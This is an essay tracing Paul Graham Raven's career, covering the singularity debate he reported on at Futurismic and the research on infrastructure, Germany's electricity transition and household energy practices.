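# Paul Graham Raven: from editing Futurismic to academic futures research

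## The technological singularity and its critics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology, usually in the form of AI that improves itself, advances beyond human control or prediction. People who expect it and want to help bring it about safely are called singularitarians. Statisticians, engineers and novelists have argued about the idea for decades. In the late 2000s, part of the argument took place on blogs, and posts such as Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) relayed it to science fiction readers.

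### From Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

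Good's premises don't specify how much each round of redesign adds, and the outcome depends almost entirely on that. If each round yields half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and progress levels off. If each round instead yields at least as much as the last, progress continues until it reaches physical limits, and it becomes very steep if the rounds also get shorter.

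Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected a break with the past, at which "our models must be discarded", and he based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that could do this at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

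Vinge did not believe that laws could prevent the singularity, since anyone who held back would give competitors an advantage. But he described how it could fail to happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

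In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave dates for the singularity. He predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that the singularity would follow in 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. He based these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology continues biological evolution and that each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially.

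In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil uses a lake to explain why people fail to notice exponential growth. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of the water for months. Seven more doublings increase their area 128-fold, and they cover the whole lake. In his models, the rate of technical change doubles every decade. It runs at twice the 2000 rate for the first ten years, four times the 2000 rate for the next ten, and so on up to 1,024 times. The twenty-first century would then contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

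Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole is predictable even though nobody can predict a single research project. He compares it to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics describe the behaviour of the whole very reliably. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can explain why the motions of molecules average out, whereas Kurzweil's main evidence that technology behaves in the same way is that the curves have been smooth so far.

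Vinge and Kurzweil also describe slightly different events. Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which forecasting is impossible, but Kurzweil extends his curves past it, a tension that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil's method also differs from the usual approach in futures research, or futures studies, which is the study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Its practitioners usually compare several futures and ask what would lead to each, while Kurzweil follows one set of curves to one date.

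### Nordmann's objection to the curve

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. In one contribution, *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, rejected the idea and denied that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived into the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, could name few comparable changes in his own lifetime besides computing and the birth-control pill. He attributed the sharp upturn around 1750 in the familiar chart of productivity to capitalism. New markets and a finer division of labour make an economy grow, but neither is the same as technological progress.

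Nordmann's argument about extrapolation is stronger. Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, held for so long partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on keeping to it. Brain science has no such road map. He gives the example of links between brain and computer. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated that such links would match speech by 2020. Nordmann remarked that if the trend continued a little further, the computer would transmit our thoughts before we think them. Each bit requires great concentration from the user, which the trend line does not measure. Removing that burden would take far more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and a rising bit rate does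 not provide it.

Nordmann argued that so many clever people believed the story because of how large research projects work. An engineer, a physiologist and an economist who collaborate must take one another's claims on trust, and all of them want the project to succeed, so nobody has much reason to challenge an extravagant promise. He thought this harmed public debate by drawing attention to imaginary dilemmas and away from the problems that existing technologies cause.

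Kurzweil responded brusquely that month, telling the *New York Times* that the critics had evidently not read his book. The blog post *The Post-Humans Among Us* (2008) reproduces the passage. The book does offer a partial answer. Kurzweil accepts that every single technology runs into limits, but he counts the integrated circuit as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, each of which took over as the previous one faltered, and expects three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth. The four past successions give his prediction some support but do not guarantee a fifth. They also concern only computing, whereas Nordmann objected to extending the curve to other fields.

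A reader who signed as TomC gave a better response in the comments under Nordmann's article in September 2009. TomC began listing inventions since about 1957, expecting to agree with Nordmann, but gave up that view as the list grew to include pacemakers, satellites, magnetic resonance imaging and the internet. TomC also made the more important point that past acceleration is evidence for a singularity but not a requirement for one, which depends on whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. That is correct, so Nordmann's objection seriously weakens Kurzweil's timetable but barely affects Good's argument, which does not rely on a trend of accelerating progress.

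In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distrusted Kurzweil's curve for a gloomier reason. Kurzweil saw steady progress with hiccups, while Aaronson saw a few improbable victories in constant danger from human malice and stupidity. Kurzweil's data run smoothly through two world wars and a depression, but twentieth-century data can't show whether we will avoid the planetary catastrophe Aaronson feared, one that leaves no survivors to start over.

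### Stross's three arguments and the replies

The science fiction novelist Charles Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011 because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept taking him for a believer. He began by conceding that he could not rule out a "hard take-off", in which a human-level AI rapidly raises itself to something like godhood, but he thought it unlikely.

Most of Stross's case concerns what people want from machines. He argued that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and survived because it helped those bodies survive, but engineers have no use for most of it. Buyers want a car that understands where they are going but doesn't argue about the destination, so he expected developers to leave out laziness, moods and, above all, motives of the machine's own. He also argued that if a program is conscious, switching it off may be murder, and that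 societies may restrict research on conscious programs as they restrict destructive research on human embryos. He expected AI to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and he sketched a design, borrowed from the writer Karl Schroeder, in which the AI's sense of self attaches to the person it serves. Such a machine would have no more wish to bootstrap itself to higher intelligence than a person's right hand has.

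Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group, replied within days. He wrote that some people do want an AI that improves itself, and "just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it". If one country shut the work down, he added, they would move to another. The New Atlantis, which reported the reply, compared this to the logic of revolutionary communism, in which the goal comes to justify any means. That may be a fair political criticism, but Anissimov's point is still a strong reply to Stross. Stross's argument depends on nearly everyone choosing not to build such an AI, and a single capable group could build it anyway.

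Anissimov also replied that engineers need not copy the human brain to build intelligence, just as they did not copy birds to build aeroplanes or fish to build submarines. He had already maintained, in the 2009 reply that Futurismic relayed, that people can engineer intelligence. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarised the exchange that June, placing the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on Anissimov's side and Alex Knapp of *Forbes* against them. Knapp held that computers excel at particular kinds of thinking but would never have the independence or breadth to set off an intelligence explosion.

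Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* has since treated the comparison with flight more carefully, as a dispute about forecasting. One side argues that because evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, the date at which engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle can't help predict when people will fly. Historical data on engines contradict this objection, but flight is a single case, chosen with its outcome already known. In 1965, Good had taken a middle view, arguing that designers would need to understand the brain better and that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was partly right, since today's AI runs on artificial neural networks that borrow a loose idea from the brain and nothing from the rest of human physiology.

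Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also replied. He doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and thought "intelligence" was about as vague a word as "betterness", but in *Stross on Singularity* he called the essay a bit of a rant. He wrote that most thoughtful believers would agree that programmers will make machines obliging where they can. He argued that we can infer little from this about when such AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, or how fast the world economy will then grow.

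Stross then questioned mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. He did not call it impossible, but he predicted a fight over it worse than the one over abortion, because a working upload would suggest that there is no immortal soul, and believers would defend the hope that their dead are in heaven. Human minds also evolved to run bodies in a physical world, and Stross suspected that the body would be harder to reproduce than the mind. He knew the roboticist Hans Moravec's writings on uploading well, and quoted his comparison of a human mind in cyberspace to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

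One commenter beneath the essay, a believer in the immortal soul, answered that Christians have long discussed self-aware beings without souls and would have no fundamental difficulty with another kind. Religious opposition would have to hold everywhere to stop the technology, and it varies a good deal from country to country. Hanson answered the practical point much as he had before, saying that unmodified uploads would probably lose out in the long run, but that this leaves open whether they would come before powerful hand-written AI and how long they would dominate. Stross gives decent reasons to expect uploading to be contentious and awkward, but few to expect that it will not happen.

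Stross's last argument was against the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. It holds that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours may be simulated. Stross thought this could make a good high-tech religion, since nobody inside a simulation can test it. He also doubted that anyone able to build a simulation would bother with ancestors as primitive as us. Hanson replied that a tiny share of a huge number can still be large. To illustrate with invented figures, if there are a trillion descendants and one in a million runs a simulation, there will be a million simulations. With a billion people in each, the simulated would far outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Stross's complaint that the idea is untestable stands, but it has little to do with whether a singularity will happen, and the essay's case against one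 would be just as strong without it.

### The dispute in late 2026

Some leaders of the AI industry now say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was in it, though he described a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is milder than the event Vinge described. Much of the serious disagreement is now about how fast the singularity will happen rather than whether it will.

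Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the believers' position as three claims: that AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and that the world will then change radically and very soon, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Williams, who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*, doubts the speed and scale predicted in all three. He thinks improvement may be slower than the believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual, partly because extraordinary things seldom happen. But he holds that the best sceptical arguments are not objections to the predicted direction of change, and that none is conclusive.

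The evidence he cites would have surprised both sides in 2011. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2026 an AI system produced a computer-checked proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have independently verified the proof.

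These results refute any argument that machines need a human body or a human evolutionary past to do original intellectual work of the highest order. They are much weaker evidence about the third claim. A computer can check a finished proof line by line, so an AI system can fail many times with little consequence. Clinical trials and power stations allow neither this kind of checking nor such harmless failure.

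Stross's forecast about what people would want has held up worst. Companies are using AI to build better AI, much as Anissimov said somebody would. Williams reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR also found that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. The image of the serving hand has held up better, in that people still choose the tasks these systems work on.

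Nordmann's warning about curves still applies, because the believers still rely on them. Their favourite now tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. According to Williams, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019, or a little over threefold a year, and has doubled every three or four months since 2024, or eight- to sixteenfold a year. Nobody has shown that such a trend must continue, or that it carries over from software to the rest of the economy. Unlike in 2008, however, forecasters who took AI trends seriously can now point to some successes. Williams judges that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's progress up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. He concludes that sceptics, himself included, must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily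 in collective decisions.

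## Editing Futurismic and writing about science fiction, about 2008 to 2011

Futurismic, where Paul Graham Raven followed the argument between Stross and Anissimov, was a website about the near future. Jeremy Lyon, an interface designer, founded it. In January 2004 Boing Boing (2004) recommended it as a group blog run by science fiction writers who would soon start buying stories for $100 each. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Futurismic*, the site had a news blog, a column about science or science fiction, and a fiction section that usually ran one story a month from September 2004. The stories had to be set on Earth in the near future and deal with the more immediate effects of current developments.

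Raven joined Futurismic as a blogger in 2006. The site's *Staff* page describes him as a museum library assistant who read and wrote outside working hours. By February 2008 he was the new editor-in-chief, and Futurismic (2008) promised that fiction would return on 3 March after a gap of about a year. io9's *A Bright Future Vision, For A Change* reported that he thought science fiction should be more optimistic about the future. SF Encyclopedia, however, describes the later stories as pessimistic and a "worrying number" of the site's stories as military.

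Christopher East chose the fiction, as he had since 2004. In December 2008, Futurismic announced that the anthologist Rich Horton had picked Jason Stoddard's "Willpower" for a collection of the year's best online fiction, the first time one of the site's stories had made a best-of-the-year anthology. In *Reviews of books that don’t exist*, Raven later described persuading the novelist Adam Roberts to review imaginary books for the site as one of the coups of his editorship.

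Raven paid for Futurismic's stories himself. He hoped that good fiction would bring in more readers and that more readers would bring in advertising, but the site earned close to nothing. In October 2010 he asked readers to help nominate two of the past year's eleven stories for a prize, and with a few days to go only three had replied. That autumn he told readers that he could no longer afford to buy fiction, and the last story came out in December. The blog continued, and in June 2011 he still hoped to start buying stories again, but he never did. It is less clear when and why he stopped editing the site. The blog was still active in September 2011, and Lyon later took back the domain name.

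During these years Raven was also reviews editor of *Interzone*, Britain's longest-running science fiction magazine, and ran a music review site called The Dreaded Press. He also kept a personal blog, *velcro city tourist board*, whose subjects he lists as science fiction, social theory, climate futures, infrastructure, utopian narratology and "sometimes cats". Later posts discuss China Miéville's *The Last Days of New Paris* and compare dystopias to Daniel Kahneman's "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and asks why.

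Raven evidently also wrote the Strange Horizons review of Bruce Sterling's collection *Gothic High-Tech*, since the reviewer mentions having published one of its stories at Futurismic. He finds that only three of the stories first appeared in an English-language science fiction magazine of serious standing. His essay on Roberts is written as a review of an imaginary remix of one of Roberts's books. It earned a nomination for a non-fiction award, which amused him because the essay was, on at least one level, completely fictional.

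Raven at first reported on the singularity neutrally. In June 2008 he rounded up reactions to *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the subject. The comics writer Warren Ellis had advised people to read "Flying Spaghetti Monster" wherever they saw the word "singularity". George Dvorsky had replied that denying the singularity would one day seem as irresponsible as denying global warming. Raven asked his readers whether the singularity was a literary metaphor or a looming likelihood. His posts became more opinionated over the next three years. Several, including the harshest, are unsigned, but their first-person details fit Raven.

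### Whether the technology will come

When Stross published his case against the singularity in June 2011, Raven called himself "kind of an AI agnostic". He argued that only a conclusive success could settle whether human-level AI is possible, because a failure gives both sides something new to argue about. Futurismic's next instalment, *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), covered Alex Knapp's reply to Anissimov. Knapp had written that nobody yet knew how much of human thinking works, and that talk of working around the problem was "magical thinking". Raven called this kind of position "neurological exceptionalism", the theory that consciousness emerges from having a human body and is too complex for hardware alone to reproduce. He said he knew too little about the science to judge it.

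The same post quoted the molecular biologist Athena Andreadis, who had a more specific objection to copying minds into computers. Large parts of the brain interpret signals from the body and the environment. Andreadis argued that without corrections from the body, a brain can misjudge to the point of hallucination, as happens with phantom limbs.

After about a week, Raven concluded that both sides were arguing from philosophical positions that nobody could yet prove. He saw a similar deadlock between Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. As he understood them, Norvig thought statistical analysis of enough data could reproduce a system's behavior without anyone understanding why it behaves that way, while Chomsky rejected attempts to recreate a system without that understanding.

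Raven was right that one working machine would prove such machines possible, while failed attempts could not prove them impossible. But he was too quick to call the dispute insoluble, because engineers could answer part of it by trying to build one. In a later exchange that Futurismic relayed, Knapp argued that people were unlikely to design a general intelligence because they did not know the physical principles behind human intelligence. Raven noted that this put Knapp on Chomsky's side.

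Since then, engineers have largely followed the approach Raven attributed to Norvig. They train AI systems on enormous amounts of data and only partly understand how those systems reach their answers, yet one such system helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Engineers did not need neuroscientists to explain human intelligence first. Chomsky's demand for an explanation has not been met, and Andreadis's objection does not apply to these systems because it concerns copies of human brains. The success Raven was waiting for came one ability at a time, and the argument continues.

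Raven took a firmer position in July 2011 in his Futurismic post *Singularity linkage*. He was responding to Anissimov's claim that getting the singularity right "pretty much outweighs all other concerns", since a bad one could kill everyone rather than "just" billions. Raven wrote that he understood the risk but was not convinced it was likely. He considered other problems far more immediate, among them energy, sanitation, climate change and the lack of truly democratic government. He compared the danger of a sudden singularity to that of an asteroid strike, which people should prepare for in proportion to its probability, though at the time he thought asteroids were more pressing.

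But Raven mostly answers Anissimov's claim about the size of the loss by discussing its probability. People often compare such risks by multiplying the two. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, more than a certain loss of five million. So to rank the singularity below sanitation, Raven needed to say roughly how improbable he thought it was, and he didn't. The asteroid comparison avoids this problem because a large enough asteroid could also kill everyone, so only the probabilities need comparing.

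That comparison is much weaker now. An asteroid impact is not much more likely than it was in 2011, but AI companies now use AI to build better AI, the first step in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. By Raven's own rule, the response to a possible singularity should now be much larger than the response to asteroids. His other examples, bad sanitation and climate change, hold up better because they are already killing people, and a small chance of a greater disaster does not make those deaths matter less.

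### How the believers behave

Raven wrote more often about singularitarians than about the technology they predicted. In one post he said he was far more interested in how ideas "spread and mutate" in a networked society than in the promises of the technology. In March 2009 he responded on Futurismic to Anissimov's attack on Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*. Anissimov had complained that its future was too much like 2005, "oddly copied-and-pasted into space". Raven replied that Anissimov was treating science fiction as a "prediction engine", an idea he traced to the early magazine editor Hugo Gernsback. He argued that the genre is mainly a tool for examining the present.

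Both men answered in the comments. Anissimov promised to be nicer, but said that science fiction writers can strongly influence how people see the future, so he had reason to object when one of them told people to forget the singularity. Stross thought this overestimated his influence, since one episode of *Buffy* or *Lost* had about as big an audience as the best-selling novel of any year. He added that he had written the stories in *Accelerando* between 1999 and 2003, drawing on mailing-list discussions from the early 1990s, and joked that if they sounded like cocktail-party talk from 2005, he would count that as a successful prediction. Raven's distinction seems too neat here, since a novelist can examine the present and still be pleased to get the future right. Anissimov's point about influence also still holds, because a story can shape expectations whether or not its author meant it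 as a forecast.

Raven's harshest post, *The Singularity is the deus ex machina of the transhumanist narrative*, appeared on Futurismic in the first half of 2011. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Raven described himself as a fellow traveller, but he criticized the branch of singularitarianism that follows Kurzweil. He began with an essay in *H+ Magazine* by Extropia DaSilva, apparently a pseudonym. DaSilva argued that some transhumanists use the singularity as a deus ex machina, a contrived device that rescues a hopeless plot from outside. When someone doubts that a goal is achievable within their lifetimes, these transhumanists answer that the singularity will fix it. They can even dismiss a conflict with the laws of physics by supposing that a superintelligence will rewrite the laws, so no evidence can count against their belief.

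Raven agreed but saw some use in the idea. People and their technologies slowly change each other, and a story that compresses this process into a single moment makes it much easier to notice. He doubted that he would have discovered transhumanism without such stories. But he thought the compressed version resembles the last trumpet of apocalyptic religions, and that people tend to take metaphors literally. He suspected that everyone secretly wants something to swoop in and solve their problems. He wrote that religions and singularitarianism both come from intellectual laziness, and ended by calling transhumanism a philosophy and singularitarianism a cult.

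The argument works against anyone who answers every doubt this way, but it does not justify calling the whole movement a cult. Kurzweil gave dates for his predictions, so they can turn out to be wrong. In the 2009 comments, Anissimov had already said that many singularitarians thought it entirely plausible that a successful singularity would never occur, but considered the cause important. By July 2011 Raven himself was describing the more serious believers in much the same way, paraphrasing them as saying that nobody can rule the event out and that it would be disruptive enough to deserve some thought beforehand.

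He also apologised, particularly to Stross, for having presented the June argument as a "slap-fight". A post by the futurist Jamais Cascio had prompted the apology. Cascio described two opposite camps, one expecting technology to destroy humanity and the other expecting it to turn people into something better. He argued that both views encourage people to give up, since both treat the future as something that happens to them. Raven thought Cascio had a point. The criticism applies better to Kurzweil's curves than to Anissimov, whom Raven had quoted only days earlier urging "responsible effort towards beneficial AI".

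Raven also doubted that the movement understood publicity. Early in 2011 the blogger Nikola Danaylov announced that transhumanism had already won because it was appearing in *Time* and on *The Daily Show*. Raven replied on Futurismic that Danaylov had mistaken a small circle for the public, and guessed that fewer than one in ten people on a British street would recognise the word. He expected journalists to look for a leader, settle on Kurzweil and then treat the movement as a gang of mad scientists. He was half right about the leader, judging by one article published years later. BioEdge's *The transhumanist project and personal autonomy* opened with Google, the investor Peter Thiel and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, putting rich businessmen where Raven had expected Kurzweil.

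### Who would benefit

In the summer of 2011, Raven took up the believers' wealth in *Technohaberdashery*, a Futurismic post about a shop selling electronic components. He wrote that he increasingly suspected Kurzweil's singularity of showing "only the parts of the future reserved for shareholders". He warned against both falling for this fantasy and dismissing all of transhumanism because the fantasy was ludicrous, and admitted that he had made both mistakes. He thought real transhumanism was already happening on a small scale. One man had persuaded Mercedes to sponsor his prosthetic hand, and another had replaced his glass eye with a camera. Raven predicted more of this, some of it in back-street surgeries, but no uploading of human minds "any time soon", and nobody has uploaded one in the fifteen years since.

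That September, the blog's notice for the Singularity Summit in New York mocked the overwhelmingly male list of speakers and the ticket price of $350 for one day or $585 for two.

Raven developed the argument after his Futurismic years. *Bigger, better, faster, (Max) More! (a.k.a. Reading up on transhumanism)* is his review of *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that Max More and Natasha Vita-More edited to give the movement a canon. In a passage quoted in the blog post *We’re reading up on TRANSHUMANISM (Paul Graham Raven/Arc)*, he wrote that the book lacks community and society. When society does come up, he wrote, it is usually as a source of rules that restrict the individual. The subtitle of his 2015 article *Who wants to live forever?* calls transhumanism a "vision of the future for wealthy white males".

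Progress in AI cannot refute this complaint as it refuted Knapp's, because this one does not depend on the technology failing. If anything, it matters more if the technology works, since there is then something valuable to share or keep. Raven's own example suggests that useful technologies do not automatically reach everyone, though a believer could answer that many inventions start as luxuries and become cheap. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he pointed out that we already have technologies that extend and improve human life, and he named clean water first. That technology is old and well understood, but it helps only people who have been connected to a supply.

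## Research on infrastructure and sustainability at Sheffield and Lund

Raven contrasted transhumanist promises with clean water, which reaches people through infrastructure. Infrastructure includes systems such as water mains, power grids and roads, which other activities depend on and which people mostly notice when they fail. Infrastructure researchers study a slower kind of change than the singularity. They ask why these systems are so hard to change and how they sometimes change anyway.

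### What makes something infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that a system becomes infrastructure in relation to what particular people do with it. They therefore asked when something is an infrastructure, rather than what one is. They found it inaccurate to picture infrastructure, as most people do, as a thing that other things run on, the way trains run on tracks. A cook treats the water system as part of making dinner, a city planner treats it as a variable in a complex equation, and a plumber treats it as the job itself. Similarly, the internet does not help a blind person communicate if they have no Braille terminal.

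They listed eight features of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and social arrangements. It supports tasks without anyone having to reassemble it each time, and it reaches beyond a single event or place. Members of a group learn to take it for granted, while outsiders have to study it. It shapes people's habits and is shaped by them. For example, generations of typists learned the QWERTY layout, so computer keyboards inherited its limitations. It connects to other systems through standards. It grows on an "installed base" of older equipment, as when optical fibres run along old railway lines. Finally, it becomes visible when it breaks.

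The definition came out of a failed project, the Worm Community System, which was software meant to link about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm in some 120 laboratories. The designers worked closely with several of the biologists, and Star and Ruhleder, the project's ethnographers, interviewed and observed more than 100 over three years. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many used the early web instead. Although the designers had built an infrastructure in the everyday sense of the word, by Star and Ruhleder's definition it was one only for the few biologists whose daily work came to rely on it.

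This definition makes it awkward to draw up an inventory, since the same pipe counts as infrastructure for one person and not for another. But it does explain why sound engineering and satisfied test users are not enough. The idea of the installed base also helps explain why large systems rarely start from scratch. It is less helpful in explaining how a whole country could replace one system with another, which is the subject of a separate body of research.

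### German electricity and the multi-level perspective

A sociotechnical transition is a shift from one system of technology, rules and habits to another. The leading theory of such transitions is the multi-level perspective, whose three levels Wesche and Hendriks (2026) explain in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*. New technologies start in niches, protected places where they can survive while they are still expensive and unreliable. They compete with an established system and its "regime" of rules and institutions, which sunk investments, routines and lobbying keep stable. The third level, the "landscape", consists of outside developments such as wars, recessions and slow cultural change.

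In the standard version, a transition has four phases. First, outsiders experiment with a new technology. It then finds a small market, which brings steadier money and a settled design. Next it competes with the old system in mainstream markets, helped by any outside pressure that weakens the regime. Finally, the new system replaces the old one, and people come to see it as normal.

Wesche and Hendriks illustrate this with German electricity, where the share produced from renewables rose from 3.6 percent in 1990 to 44.6 percent in 2022. The 1986 Chernobyl accident turned many Germans against nuclear power, and some citizens, farmers and anti-nuclear activists put up wind turbines to show there was an alternative. In 1990 parliament obliged utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90 percent of the retail price. The law passed almost by accident, because reunification preoccupied the government,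 and nobody expected it to do much. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought renewables were unlikely ever to supply more than 4 percent of Germany's electricity.

The utilities soon lobbied against the law, and in 1997 the government proposed to cut the payments. Environmental groups, metalworkers, farmers and churches protested, and parliament rejected the cut. After the 1998 election, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens guaranteed fixed payments for twenty years. The renewable share grew from 6.6 percent in 2000 to 15.9 percent in 2009. Newcomers such as households and farmers built most of the new capacity. In 2010 the established utilities still produced only 6.5 percent of the country's renewable electricity, having invested in new coal and gas plants instead.

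Those plants turned out to be a bad investment. Wind and solar farms cost very little to run once built, so they supply the market first. The most expensive plant still needed sets the wholesale price. Suppose demand at noon is 60 gigawatts and wind and sun provide 25. The other plants then supply the remaining 35, the most expensive ones stay switched off, and the price falls for all those still running. The financial crisis had already reduced demand. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the government also reversed its recent decision to keep nuclear plants open. Three years later E.ON, one of the four big utilities, put its conventional power stations in a separate company.

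The change was expensive for consumers as well. The surcharge that paid for renewables rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, it rose from about €46 to €218. Cheap Chinese panels bankrupted many German manufacturers. From 2017, the government replaced fixed payments with auctions, which suited large companies.

Renewables have kept growing. According to Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time* (2026), wind and solar alone produced 44 percent of German electricity in 2025, just ahead of fossil fuels at 43 percent. Kyllmann (2026), in *Renewables cover 61% of Germany’s electricity needs so far this year*, reported that renewables met 60.7 percent of consumption from January to September 2026, partly because of favourable winds. The official figure for July to September,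 in Destatis' *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026* (2026), is 65.4 percent of the electricity that domestic producers fed into the grid. These percentages measure slightly different things, and none of the 2026 figures covers a full year, but all are far above Merkel's 4 percent.

The German story fits the three levels well, but the main objection to the multi-level perspective is that almost any story would. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, pointed out that researchers had applied it to steamships, American factories and rock 'n' roll. When a case did not match the standard pattern, they added another pattern instead of testing the theory against a rival. Sorrell compared this to a doctor inferring a disease from symptoms, except that a doctor may consider several diseases. He also thought the theory gave too much weight to rules and too little to physical things.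 Roads and pipelines last for decades and cost a great deal to replace, and he thought this was at least as important a reason why systems resist change. Star and Ruhleder's concept of the installed base supports this view.

The German case shows how loose the categories can be. Wesche and Hendriks count the 1998 election, like Fukushima, as an external shock. But the Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, whose members had put up some of the early turbines, so the election was hardly external to the struggle over electricity. The theory also gives no clear way to predict which shocks will matter. Fukushima helped to destabilise the old regime, whereas the pandemic did not disrupt the spread of renewables.

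Defenders have made real improvements. They now separate the regime, meaning the rules, from the physical system more clearly than they once did, and they describe four different routes that a transition can take. Wesche and Hendriks add that many case studies have made the theory more robust. That is a weak answer to Sorrell, because a theory that can absorb any case gains little from absorbing another. Comparisons between countries would be more convincing. Frank Geels, who developed the full version of the theory in 2002, and several colleagues did compare Germany with the United Kingdom in 2016. (An R. P. J. M. Raven also appears as Geels's co-author in this literature. Judging by the initials, this is not Paul Graham Raven.)

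### Laundry, heating and social practice theory

Social practice theory is a family of theories that explain social change through shared routines, or practices, made of materials, meanings and competences. Doing the laundry, for example, takes a machine and detergent, an idea of what counts as clean, and the skill to judge when a shirt needs washing. The theory is more concerned with what people use electricity for than with how it is generated, which can change from coal to wind without anyone at home noticing. A policymaker might ask how to get people to buy more efficient washing machines, while a practice theorist would ask why they wash so much. The theory has no levels, since it treats governments and markets as made up of practices too.

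In *Challenging social norms to recraft practices*, Sahakian, Rau and colleagues (2021) applied the theory in ENERGISE, a trial that began in late 2018 and involved 306 households in eight European countries. The researchers set two four-week challenges: to heat the home to no more than 18°C, and to halve the number of laundry loads. Households had signed up without knowing what the challenges would be. Researchers first talked with them about their habits, using pictures to question norms such as the sparkling white shirts of detergent advertisements. They then handed out kits, which included an apron and stain remover for laundry and warm socks for heating.

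On average, households lowered their living room temperature by 1°C and did one fewer load of laundry a week. CORDIS's *How households can accelerate the transition to renewable energy*, a page from the European Union's research information service, puts the energy saving from 1°C at around 6 percent. Before the trial, about half the participants judged whether clothes were dirty mainly by how long they had worn them, and a quarter went by smell. By the end, those proportions had roughly swapped. One British household put ties in the freezer to remove odours, and parents in several countries handed unwashed clothes back to their children as clean.

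Work constrained participants more. Many thought it unacceptable to wear the same clothes to the office two days in a row, so some Danish households rotated outfits. In the heating challenge, families disagreed about what was comfortable, and 18°C was too cold for elderly people who moved little and for people who sat at home working all day. But some participants slept better in a cool bedroom and came to associate lower temperatures with good health.

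The results are encouraging but not strong proof. Sahakian and colleagues chose volunteers who were varied but not statistically representative. They compared households with their own earlier habits, and every household took on both challenges, so the weather or simply taking part may account for some of the change. Follow-up surveys a few months later found that the reductions had continued in most countries, and a 2023 survey suggested that Dutch and Finnish participants had kept up their new habits. By then, though, Europe's energy crisis had given everyone a reason to turn the heating down.

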